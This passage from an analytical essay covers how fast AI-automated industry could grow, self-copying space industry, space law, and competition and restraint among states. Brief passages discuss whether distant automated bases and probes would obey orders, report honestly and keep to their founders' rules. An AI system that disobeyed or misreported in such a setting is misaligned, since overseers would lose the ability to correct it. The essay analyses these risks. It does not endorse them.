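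The estimate of factory space may be too optimistic, because it assumes that a humanoid factory could produce about 6,000 robots a year in a building the size of RoboFab, which now makes 150 to 500. RoboFab's low output may reflect a lack of orders rather than a lack of room, and car factories reach a similar density of output. But nobody has yet run a humanoid factory at close to that rate.

Growth is somewhat faster in Binder's economic model, in which robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years of full automation. In both, the first wave would depend on ordinary factories and suppliers, so new plants and large orders for reducers would appear at least six months before most of the robots did. This would give governments some warning, though six months is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

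### Where the workers came from

Every fast industrial build-up on record drew its workers from outside the growing industry. American war plants hired the unemployed and millions of women who had not had paid jobs, and Chinese mills and factories hired people from the countryside. Guaranteed demand and secure supplies let output double in a year or two, but only while there were people left to hire. No industry has ever manufactured its own workers, so the records cannot show whether doing so would let growth continue once there was no one left to hire.

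If 10 million new humanoid robots a year could each do the work of four full-time employees, as Binder assumes, they would add the equivalent of 40 million workers annually, about a quarter of the American workforce. Interact Analysis estimates that only about one in ten of the humanoids produced in 2025, or roughly 2,000 robots, went to real-world work of any kind.

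## Calculations of expansion beyond Earth

An industrial base on Earth competes with people for land, fuel and clean air. In space it would avoid that competition and have far more energy and material. Shubov puts the asteroid belt at about 3 × 10¹⁸ tonnes of rock, metal and carbon compounds, nearly three million times the mass of everything people have built, and Mercury at a hundred times the mass of the belt. Sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun is over six times as strong as at Earth, and a collector in orbit can receive it continuously.

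People are expensive to keep in space because they need air, food, radiation shielding and usually a way home. Machines need none of these, but the first ones must still come from Earth. Shubov puts the price of launch to low Earth orbit around 2020 at $1,400 per kilogram. For a trip that needs a further 10 km per second of velocity change, a chemical rocket must leave orbit with about 11 kg for every kilogram it delivers, which raises the price to roughly $15,400 per kilogram. Delivering a 100-tonne seed factory would then cost about $1.5 billion. Shipping a million tonnes of machinery a year would cost $15 trillion annually, so a large base has to build its own machinery. If it can make all its parts, launch cost matters only for the seed factory.

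### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates what it would take to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. The launches would draw power from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors around the Sun, built from material taken from Mercury.

The calculation starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch. A tenth of that energy launches material into space, and the rest goes into refining it or is lost. Half of the material can be made into collectors. Each batch takes five years to become working collectors in orbit, which then power more mining.

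The feedback is very strong. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance catches about 9,000 watts, so about 300 watts go into lifting material. Lifting a kilogram takes 9 megajoules, so in a year those 300 watts lift about 1,050 kg. Half of this becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kg per square metre:

525 / 3.9 = 135 square metres of new collector a year

Without the five-year wait, the swarm would double in about two days. With the wait, the formula for construction lags gives *g* = 135 · exp(−5*g*), so *g* = 0.98 a year and the doubling time is eight and a half months, nearly all of it due to the wait.

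Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days. The simpler calculation here gives 36 years, and shows how much depends on the wait:

| Time to turn material into working collectors | Doubling time | Time to use up Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 36 years |
| 10 years | 15 months | 63 years |

Less efficient collectors would matter less. Armstrong and Sandberg write that the time needed scales linearly with the available energy, but halving the energy adds only about five years to the 36 years.

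The calculation treats collectors as the only capital, but mines, refineries and launchers would have to multiply too. Most of the planet's material would be launched in the last four years. Launching even half the planet in that time would mean lifting about 700 times the mass of steel the world makes in a year, every second.

Heat could be a harder limit. Lifting all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Even if launchers on the surface wasted only a tenth of that as heat and all the refining happened elsewhere, releasing half of the waste heat in the last four years would bring the surface to about 3,600 K, twice the melting point of iron. Keeping the surface at 1,000 K would make the work take more than a thousand years. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling only as a worry about the planet's core.

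A swarm may not need all of Mercury, though. The paper's weight allowance is enough for half a millimetre of solid iron, but the paper predicts that the collectors would be mostly film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. If collectors weighed a hundredth of the allowance, a hundredth of Mercury would be enough, and the surface could shed the heat in about 20 years at 1,000 K. So the 31-year figure is doubtful for the whole planet, but a full swarm within decades does not look impossible.

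A government that judged the project by looking at Mercury would notice it late, because at a doubling time of eight and a half months, the planet would still have about 98% of its mass four years before the project ended.

### A factory that grows with its crew

Shubov gives his factory a human crew because he doubts that anyone can build a fully automatic one soon. People could operate the factory from Earth only if it were on the Moon. Setting up the first colonies beyond the Moon would take about ten years, and he puts the overall cost at $500 billion or more.

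He supports his hope of fast growth with figures for ordinary machines. A 25-tonne machine that makes thin steel pipe produces its own weight in two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. Since metal passes through about five machines before it becomes a finished product, he estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole process. The estimate covers only shaping and assembly, not mining, smelting, the power supply or the complicated parts that come from Earth.

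| Stage | Doublings since the last stage | Structure and machinery | People | Electric power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established colony | 10–12 | Several million tonnes | Tens of thousands | 20–50 gigawatts |
| Self-sufficient civilisation | 15–18 | About a trillion tonnes | A billion | 5,000–10,000 terawatts |
| Dyson sphere | 30–33 | 10¹⁹ tonnes | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹² terawatts |

The last row is inconsistent with the others. Growing from a trillion tonnes to 10¹⁹ tonnes takes only 23 doublings, for a total of about 50, as Shubov gives elsewhere.

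The crew would have to grow almost as fast as the factory. Emigration from Earth could in principle supply the first billion people, but the rest would have to be born in space. The world's population has never grown much faster than 2% a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years. At that rate, growing from a billion people to 10¹⁶ would take about 800 years, while an automated base that doubled every year would grow by the same factor in 23 years.

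Crews would slow the base's growth, but they would also give its owners and governments more ways to control it. People on site can report what is happening or refuse to take part. They could also decide to govern themselves, which would be hard to prevent from another planet.

### Launching probes to other galaxies

Once the swarm exists, Armstrong and Sandberg use its power to launch probes with electromagnetic guns or lasers. Each probe carries a replicator, the part that copies itself on arrival, and a rocket to slow it down. The launch times below assume that the whole output of the swarm goes into launching:

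| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title therefore depend on a replicator that weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg based this weight on nature, where a one-gram acorn grows into an oak that makes more acorns. The 500-tonne figure comes from a probe Freitas designed in 1980 with much more conservative technology. An acorn is weak support for the 30-gram figure, since it needs soil, water and air, and it doesn't have to build a Dyson swarm. But even the heavier replicators would take only centuries or millennia to launch, which is short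 compared with the journey.

The rocket is another weak point, as they acknowledge. A fission probe has to weigh about 31 tonnes at launch to slow a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light to a stop, and they assume that it gets 90% of the possible energy out of its fuel. At 45%, it would have to weigh about 300 times as much, and the launches would take nearly six days instead of half an hour.

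Dust could be a worse problem. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore assume that 40 probes are sent to each galaxy, since about one in 31 should survive the longest trips. The chance of survival falls exponentially with the amount of dust, so with ten times as much dust, reaching each of the farthest galaxies would take hundreds of trillions of probes.

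### Where growth becomes frontier-limited

Between stars and galaxies, travel speed limits growth, so faster copying hardly helps. Freitas's probe would need 500 years to copy itself, but replacing it with one that took a week would shorten the time needed to settle the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, by only about 0.02%.

To save time, Armstrong and Sandberg therefore have their probes fly straight to each galaxy without stopping and then send copies to its stars, so two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star. Stops can help slower probes, however, because the expansion of the universe gradually reduces a coasting probe's speed relative to the galaxies around it. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could reach 86% farther if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again.

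### Control at a distance

A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, 5 to 12 minutes to reach Mercury and 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. Operators on Earth can steer a lunar excavator, though the delay slows them down, but a robot on Mars has to react on its own to sudden events such as a falling tool. The delays matter little for governing a base. One that doubles in eight and a half months barely grows in 20 minutes, so an order to stop would arrive in time.

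Enforcing the order would be harder. NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft took more than six years to enter orbit around Mercury, on a slow route that saved fuel. If an inspector took as long, the base would grow about 600-fold before the inspector arrived. A faster ship might need only months, but someone would have to build it and keep it ready. Until a ship arrived, the government would depend on machines at the base to obey orders and report honestly.

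Orders sent between stars would arrive too late to control a fast-growing industry. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so a question and its answer would take almost eight and a half years, and a base that doubled yearly would grow about 360-fold in that time. An exchange with the Andromeda galaxy would take five million years. The founders would therefore have to decide before departure what the machines may build, how much they may take and when they must stop.

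These rules could be very detailed, because even a long legal code would add almost no weight to a probe. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, DNA stores about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. The machines could also compare spare copies of the code and correct errors before they reproduced. But accurate copying would preserve bad rules as well as good ones, and the founders could not first test the rules in the places where they would apply.

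A speaker on a show from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues that people might want to settle some rules for all their descendants while everyone still lives on or near one planet, because people will later be too dispersed to coordinate.

### Competition among settlers

Rules that slow settlers down may not survive at the frontier. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who land at a star, build up a colony and launch "seeds" to further stars. It assumes that settlers have varied or changeable aims, that colonies decide for themselves, and that whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it. In the model, after enough generations, the settlers at the frontier are those who spread fastest, whatever the founders wanted.

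Suppose a frontier colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten survive the trip. A rival could launch fewer seeds sooner, or send them farther, and still have descendants ahead of everyone else. Hanson shows that this competition continues until, on average, only one seed from each frontier colony survives to settle a new star. Almost everything the colony makes then goes into seeds that are lost on the way. A rule from the founders that settlers keep half of each star's resources for other purposes would fail at the frontier even if it were never repealed, because colonies that ignored it would reach new stars first.

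Hanson predicts that settlers would leave large amounts of slower-growing resources untouched, because few would stay behind the frontier and those who did would hurry to catch up. He also finds that settlers who follow frontier strategies would not leave their home system in earnest until growth there began to slow.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this selection needs many short hops. If probes fly directly to distant galaxies, there may be only two steps between the founders and their last descendants, so competition would have little opportunity to change anyone's aims. Settlers with other aims could also race first and use the resources later, once the frontier was too far away for them to affect it. Carrying the instruction to do so would add almost no mass to a probe. This answers much of Hanson's case, but it depends on machines that can follow a plan for millions of years and on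 long flights being safe enough to make without stops.

Early coordination could prevent the race. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. As long as every launch site is in one solar system, a government or alliance that controls them can set terms for everyone. It loses its power over new departures once independent groups have launch sites at other stars.

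Defence is a less reliable answer. Sandberg assumes that settlers can protect a claim by threatening to destroy its resources before an invader can use them. The threat would discourage attacks, but it would also make the first arrival's claim permanent, giving everyone more reason to hurry. He finds that if two groups can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins every target, because it can match the other's probes and use the surplus to make its own faster. This advantage disappears once both reach the highest speed their probes can survive.

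Extra speed can justify a great deal of waste. In Sandberg's model, a group turns a share *f* of its mass into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them, which gives a speed of

*v* = *c* · √(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. Using half the mass as fuel gives 87% of light speed, and using nine-tenths gives 99.5%. The faster group ends up with a fifth as many probes of the same weight, but they arrive about 150 million years earlier at a target a billion light-years away.

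A dominant group could send probes everywhere to stop others from settling. Armstrong and Sandberg call these "police probes" and point out that even a civilisation with no wish to use the universe might send them. Trying to prevent expansion would then require a self-expanding industrial base that reached every galaxy.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The main rules come from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Under Article II, space and celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation" by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A state therefore cannot annex Mercury, and building a factory there does not give it title to the ground.

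The treaty also guarantees states the freedom to use space, but does not settle who owns extracted material. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, hold that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would instead place resources under an international regime, but fewer than 20 states have joined it, including none of the three largest space powers.

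Supporters of the American view often compare space mining with fishing on the high seas, where fishers own their catch but not the ocean. The comparison fits mining a few tonnes of lunar ice, but not a base that takes a whole planet apart, because that would leave nothing for anyone else to use. The treaty sets no limit on quantity, so lawyers would have to argue about when extraction becomes appropriation "by means of use".

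Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it launches and registers, and ownership of launched objects, including those constructed on a celestial body, continues in space. The drafters were thinking of equipment sent from Earth. It is unclear whether the article covers a tenth-generation self-copying machine made entirely of Mercury's metal, though most governments would probably claim such a machine.

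Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty gives governments more control than the rule on appropriation does. It makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. A government could refuse to license a seed factory, or require a tested way to shut it down before licensing it. But the treaty has no inspectors or court of its own, and any party can leave on one year's notice, during which the swarm would more than double at Armstrong and Sandberg's pace.

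*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls for work on a legal framework for property claims in space before races for resources there begin. The best time to agree on one is probably before anyone knows who will win, because a state with a working base on Mercury would have little reason to give up what it had taken.

### Whether anyone would go

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature and automate any task that can be done. Given these assumptions, they make a good case that physics permits expansion on this scale. They don't estimate how long it would take to develop the machines.

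Physics also cannot show whether anyone would want to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a whole civilisation would not have to agree to it, because a religious movement, a group of space enthusiasts or people fleeing their government might go by themselves once energy was cheap enough. *The Great Filter*, another essay by Hanson, adds that competition would favour whichever settlers grew fastest. Both arguments assume that small groups could get the equipment and that nobody would stop them.

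Astronomers have found no sign of alien probes, which is some evidence about whether civilisations expand. By Armstrong and Sandberg's count, probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that civilisations may be unable to sustain exponential growth, so that the ones that last grow slowly and stay hard to see. This would have to be true of nearly every civilisation and every breakaway group within it. Probes may also be here already but hard to detect. Or intelligent life may be extremely rare, in which case the absence of visible probes is not evidence about whether civilisations choose to expand.

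## Rival states: outgrowing, restraint and points of leverage

The race that Hanson describes among settlers could begin much earlier, among states on Earth. If output doubles every year, a state that starts two years before an equal rival will produce four times as much. That ratio stays the same as long as both keep doubling yearly, because the rival's output always equals the leader's output two years earlier.

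The lead can be bigger if the others are slow to respond. Suppose a state with 25% of world output, about the American share today, grows at 0.69 a year while everyone else grows at 0.03. The time it needs to equal all the others combined is

ln(75/25) / (0.69 − 0.03) = 1.7 years

After about five years it has 90% of world output. If the rest of the world reaches the same growth rate, the leader's share stops rising:

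| When the rest match the leader's growth | Leader's share from then on |
|---|---|
| After 1 year | 39% |
| After 2 years | 56% |
| After 3 years | 71% |
| After 5 years | 90% |

No economy would reach this speed immediately. Binder expects electricity output to double in about four years during the changeover, then again in about two. If total output followed the same path, the leader would need almost six years to equal the rest of the world and almost ten to reach 90% of world output.

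### Outgrowing the world without a war

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. The essay's author, who calls the conclusions lightly held, assumes that growth speeds up as an economy expands:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, and the growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. An economy that doubles in size therefore doubles its growth rate. If one country starts twice as large as another and initially grows at 3% a year, it will be 11 times as large as the other after 30 years. If both had grown at a constant 3%, it would still be twice as large.

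Trade changes this result, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. If the United States, with 25% of world output, cut itself off from trade, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. The author concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

The author thinks the United States might get there alone, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The estimate presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a 73% share, because multiplying the 25% share itself by eight would give an impossible 200%. Britain's rise took many decades, though, and its lead did not last.

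The 50% threshold matters only if larger economies grow faster. In Binder's calculation, technology is fixed, so a small automated economy grows as fast as a large one. A state with 25% of output would then overtake the others if they failed to automate, but would not gain on them if they automated at the same time. To outgrow the world, a state therefore needs a head start, heavier reinvestment, or growth that accelerates with the size of its economy. Accelerating growth has the least data to support it.

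A single company could also try to outgrow the rest of the world. The author imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would pass the rest of the world in nine months. The author considers this unlikely. At one doubling a year, it would take almost nine years, and rivals would probably develop equally good AI in that time.

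### Copying the leader

Countries behind the technological frontier can copy what others have invented. A rival can take apart a robot it has bought, hire away engineers or train its own AI on a better AI's answers. In the 20th century, Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for long periods, partly by adopting methods developed elsewhere. Forethought treats copying as the strongest objection to the outgrowing argument.

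To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling things that everyone wants to buy. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by directing workers abroad, for example in German factories. The first robots that build robots might then be in Germany, where the government could tax them and German firms could study them. The author thinks a country could block copying only with a large and well-coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power or by an alliance of democracies that extended today's export controls on chips.

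A reader commenting on a repost of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying would be too slow to matter. If AI let the leader advance at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. The essay's author replies that those engineers would have AI too, so copying should speed up along with inventing. The two agree that a rival whose AI was six months behind might fail to keep up. The author adds that progress in AI software could slow years before the industrial expansion ended, giving other countries time to catch up.

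Their disagreement is mostly about how fast industry can grow. A six-month lead means 41% more output if industry doubles every year, but 64 times as much if it doubles every month. Binder's estimates for existing production methods support the 41% figure. If those estimates are right, a state could not turn a six-month lead in AI into economic dominance unless something else kept its rivals from expanding.

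### Depending on trade

No country makes everything that growth requires. Without imports, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. The Forethought essay supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leading country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could seek better terms by threatening to stop trading.

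That conclusion depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their production. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the others lost only one-third of theirs, its share would fall to 43%. The estimate that the loss amounts to a few weeks of slower growth also holds only if the economy doubles within weeks. At one doubling a year, recovering from a fall to one-third of previous output would take 19 months. Separating gradually would hurt less, but it would give rivals more time to copy the leader's methods.

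Suppliers have some bargaining power. In the exchange under the repost, the essay's author points out that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with that company's closest competitor. The other commenter expects a far more capable AI to bypass ASML, perhaps by buying from ASML's suppliers and building similar machines in under six months. Nobody has built such machines that quickly, so the claim depends entirely on what a future AI could do.

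A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might also split. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the first bloc. According to Forethought's analysis, this risk probably would not stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent regions from breaking away.

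### Making a lead permanent

A lead based on better technology ends when the leader runs out of improvements and other countries catch up. Land could then matter more than a head start. The United States has about 6% of the world's land, so if every country filled its territory with solar panels and factories, the American share of output might end up closer to 6% than to 90%.

Resources in space could prevent this decline. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a state that controlled most of the rest would be far ahead of everyone else. Forethought describes two ways this could happen. If states took resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 90% of output would get 90% of the solar system and could keep it permanently. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, even a country with 60% of output might end up with over 90% of the solar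 system.

Arriving in space first might give a state a large advantage. In a later podcast episode, Forethought lists the benefits as access to scarce orbital positions, more chances to learn from failures and the ability to build from material already in space. But other states would expect this, and their best chance to stop the leader would be while its rockets still had to launch from Earth.

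### Attack and deterrence

The Forethought essay sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force, but they would have a reason to use it early. In the example at the start, the rest of the world begins with three times the leader's output and five years later has a ninth of the leader's output. The leader could promise not to abuse its position, but the others could not hold it to that promise later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, a standard explanation for why states attack rivals that are growing stronger.

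Fast growth would also leave less time to settle a crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days. He believed that the American government would have chosen a riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

Sabotage is less dangerous than open attack, but it would have to be severe to make much difference. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, roughly a tenth of those installed at the site. An industrial base that doubled every year would replace a lost tenth of its capacity in eight weeks. Setting it back two years would require destroying three-quarters of it. Damaging something the base could not quickly replace, such as its only plant for advanced chips, would do much more harm for the same effort.

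A leading state with nuclear weapons can deter attacks on its factories, and a state that has fallen far behind can still use them to deter invasion, much as Russia does today with about 2% of world output and more than 5,000 warheads. But few would believe a threat of nuclear war made only to stop a rival building power stations. Deterrence therefore makes conquest less likely without preventing one state from outgrowing another. The weaker state's deterrent could also lose force if the leader used its extra output to build missile defences and track submarines.

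### From output to military force

A country can have a large economy without a large military. RealClearWorld's *Economic Power Trumps Military Might* (2011) notes that the United States had the world's largest economy for 70 years before it became a military superpower. This delay was largely a choice. Once the United States decided to arm, its yearly production of military aircraft grew 16-fold in four years. An automated economy might switch to making weapons even faster, because it would not have to train workers. Binder adds that it would need fewer soldiers to use the weapons.

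New technology usually takes longer to affect armies. *Engines of Power*, a study of how electricity changed warfare, finds that such widely useful technologies have broad but delayed military effects, which favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. During the delay, a country could have more factories than its rival without yet having a stronger army.

In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the idea that twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead. Countries have doubled their output about every 30 years, so an economy twice as large has often been about a generation ahead. The comparison fails if the larger economy has grown only by copying its existing factories, because it would then have twice as many tanks and drones but no better ones. Superior numbers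 and technology don't guarantee victory either, as the United States found in Vietnam.

### Whether authoritarian states have an advantage

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) suggest that which country is best placed to win depends on what drives AI progress. If better software is enough, the United States has the advantage, because it has most of the leading AI companies and computing power. If progress also needs better chip designs, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence because they help make chips. If it needs many more chips, made by automated factories, mines, builders and power companies matter as well. That would favour countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which can expand industry quickly.

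Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian states in general might do well at this last stage, because they can approve factories with less regulation and might be able to make people save more. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether such a state could win the industrial race even if it lost the race to build human-level AI.

China's present position gives the idea some support. It makes more than half of the world's steel, generates over twice as much electricity as the United States and installed nearly 60% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025. It could also benefit from technology invented elsewhere. In a doctoral thesis on technological change and great powers, Ding (2021) argues that spreading a widely useful technology throughout the economy can matter more than dominating the new industries around it.

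High saving would help less at the start than one might expect. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder calculates how long energy output would take to grow if new plants took half a year to come into use:

| Largest share of output invested | First doubling | Second doubling complete |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |

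A democracy that invested half of its output would complete its first doubling only about two months after a dictatorship with no limit on investment, but the gap would widen later. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half of its output doubles every 20 months, so it would grow eightfold in five years, while one that doubled every year would grow 32-fold.

Binder expects competition to push saving up, because states and companies would reinvest most of their output to keep pace with one another. He thinks a military build-up would raise saving further. Democracies have accepted such sacrifices in wartime, as when the United States spent around 40% of its output on defence in 1944. But most voters supported that war, and voters might not accept the same sacrifice for a growth target.

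Authoritarian governments can also waste what they invest. In China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, officials ordered villagers to make steel in small furnaces. Much of the metal was useless, and taking people away from farming contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions. AI might help planners avoid such mistakes, but only if they were willing to hear that a plan was failing. A commenter on the podcast page doubts that even very advanced AI could learn what people want as well as market prices reveal it. If so, a planned economy would be at a disadvantage in making consumer goods, but less so if its main customer were its own machine industry.

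The case for an authoritarian advantage is therefore strongest on permits and existing factories, and weak on saving, at least in the first years. It also depends on regulation staying fixed, but a democracy that felt threatened could change its rules quickly.

### Why restraint could fail

A government that feared the effects of rapid expansion could hold back, but Binder thinks this would be hard to sustain. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring one. If the whole United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and both would remain tempted to break the agreement.

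This argument is strongest if each state would rather get ahead than have everyone hold back. Some states might prefer joint restraint and fear only being the one that was cheated. For them, the important question is how soon they would discover a violation. Suppose two equal states agree not to expand, and one breaks the agreement. The following table assumes that its first doubling takes four years, that later ones take one year each, and that its rival goes through the same stages after a delay:

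| Delay before the rival starts | Leader's size when the rival starts | Leader's size once both double yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.04 times the rival's | 1.2 times the rival's |
| 1 year | 1.2 times the rival's | 2 times the rival's |
| 2 years | 1.4 times the rival's | 4 times the rival's |

Rivals that discovered the violation within a year would still be nearly as strong as the violator, so they could put real pressure on it to stop. If they only expanded their own industry in response, starting a year late would eventually leave them with half the violator's output. An agreement therefore needs inspectors who can find violations and penalties that work within the first few years.

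A small country that refused to join would be less of a threat than Binder implies. If it started with 1% of world output and grew at 0.69 a year against 0.03 elsewhere, it would need seven years to match the rest of the world's output, plus the time taken by its own change-over. It would also have to buy machine tools, chips and power equipment from the countries trying to restrain it.

States might find it easier to agree on a slower pace than on a stop. Growth of 10% a year would double living standards every seven years, which is faster than almost any country has managed for long. A government allowed that much growth would have less reason to cheat to raise its people's living standards, though it would still fear its rivals.

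### Points of leverage

An industrial expansion would be hard to hide. Satellites can photograph mines, power stations and large building sites, and customs records show who is buying machinery. Several of the inputs come from only a few companies or countries. ASML has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Three companies build most of the large gas turbines, and China refines most of the world's rare earths.

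Governments already use such positions. The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, an ingredient in heat-resistant magnets. Within two months, a magnet shortage had forced Ford to close a factory in Chicago for a week.

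Most of this leverage weakens as closure rises, that is, as an industrial base learns to make more of its own inputs:

| Lever | Why it works early | How it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Every new factory needs them | The base expands its own machine industry first |
| Advanced chips | Few suppliers, long construction times | Domestic chip plants, or older chips that use more power |
| Minerals | Deposits are in fixed places | Substitutes, recycling and poorer domestic ores |
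| Power plants and land | They are large and easy to see | They stay visible, but outsiders need force to stop their use |

Machine tools would probably stop being useful as leverage first. In Binder's model, machinery output doubles within months, while energy output takes years to double. Control over chips should last longer because chip plants are complex. Leverage from minerals depends less on closure, since no factory can make dysprosium, but engineers can often design around a shortage.

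Stockpiles give a growing industrial base only limited protection. If the base and its imports double every year, a reserve equal to ten years of present imports lasts three years. A supplier could therefore slow even a well-prepared state by restricting exports while the state still needed them. But restricting them too early can push the state to make the goods itself. American restrictions on chips gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and if China succeeded, the United States would lose this leverage.

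*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single state controls it. Several suppliers can check one another's power, but this arrangement could also make it harder to restrain a rival. A buyer cut off by one supplier may find another willing to sell, so all the suppliers would have to agree to the restrictions.

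### Agreements and precedents

Several international agreements that existed by late 2026 cover parts of the problem, but none of them limits how many robots or factories a country may have, or how much it may produce. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses, including precise machine tools, chip-making equipment and a few specialised robots, such as those built to withstand high radiation. Each member decides for itself what to license, and China is not a member. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Outer Space Treaty restricts claims to territory in space but doesn't limit how much a state may mine there.

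Older agreements show that states can accept such limits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so each side could see whether the others were complying. Japan gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits two years later. Two years was enough for the others to start building, but a state whose economy doubled every year could quadruple it in that time.

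The European Coal and Steel Community came closer to regulating an industrial base. In 1951 six countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority so that France and West Germany could not secretly rearm against each other. In 1980 European officials used the same treaty to impose production quotas on steelmakers. The members were allies that traded heavily with one another, so the example is more encouraging for an alliance than for the United States and China.

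States could also agree to inspections, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants in nearly every country. Inspectors of an automated economy could measure electricity use, count machine tools or check how much output went into new factories. They would have trouble telling civilian factories from military ones, because the same plant can make tractors and tanks. A limit on total capacity would therefore be easier to check than a ban on particular uses.

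*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that states can agree to share power only if they start before rapid AI progress begins. A bargain is easier while nobody knows who will win, as with claims in space. It would also have to cover space as well as factories on Earth. Forethought raises the possibility that competition over space could shape a deal between the United States and China even without a race, because each might give up a claim there in return for security at home.

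### Incentives and choices

These arguments cover what each state would gain by expanding and risk by waiting, but they aren't enough to predict what its leaders will do. In 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had roughly half of the world's manufacturing output. It spent about $13 billion rebuilding Western Europe, including industries that would later compete with its own, when it could have tried to keep every other country behind. It did so partly because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. Japan, Germany and Sweden could have built nuclear weapons but decided against it, Japan and Germany while under American protection. Leaders have also gone to war when their own advisers expected them to lose.

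## Control over the machines and over those who own them

Anyone who wants to restrain an industrial base has to control what happens inside its factories. An automated base has no workers to notice faults or report what their employers want to hide, so owners and governments would need other ways to control it.

### Inspecting a base that keeps doubling

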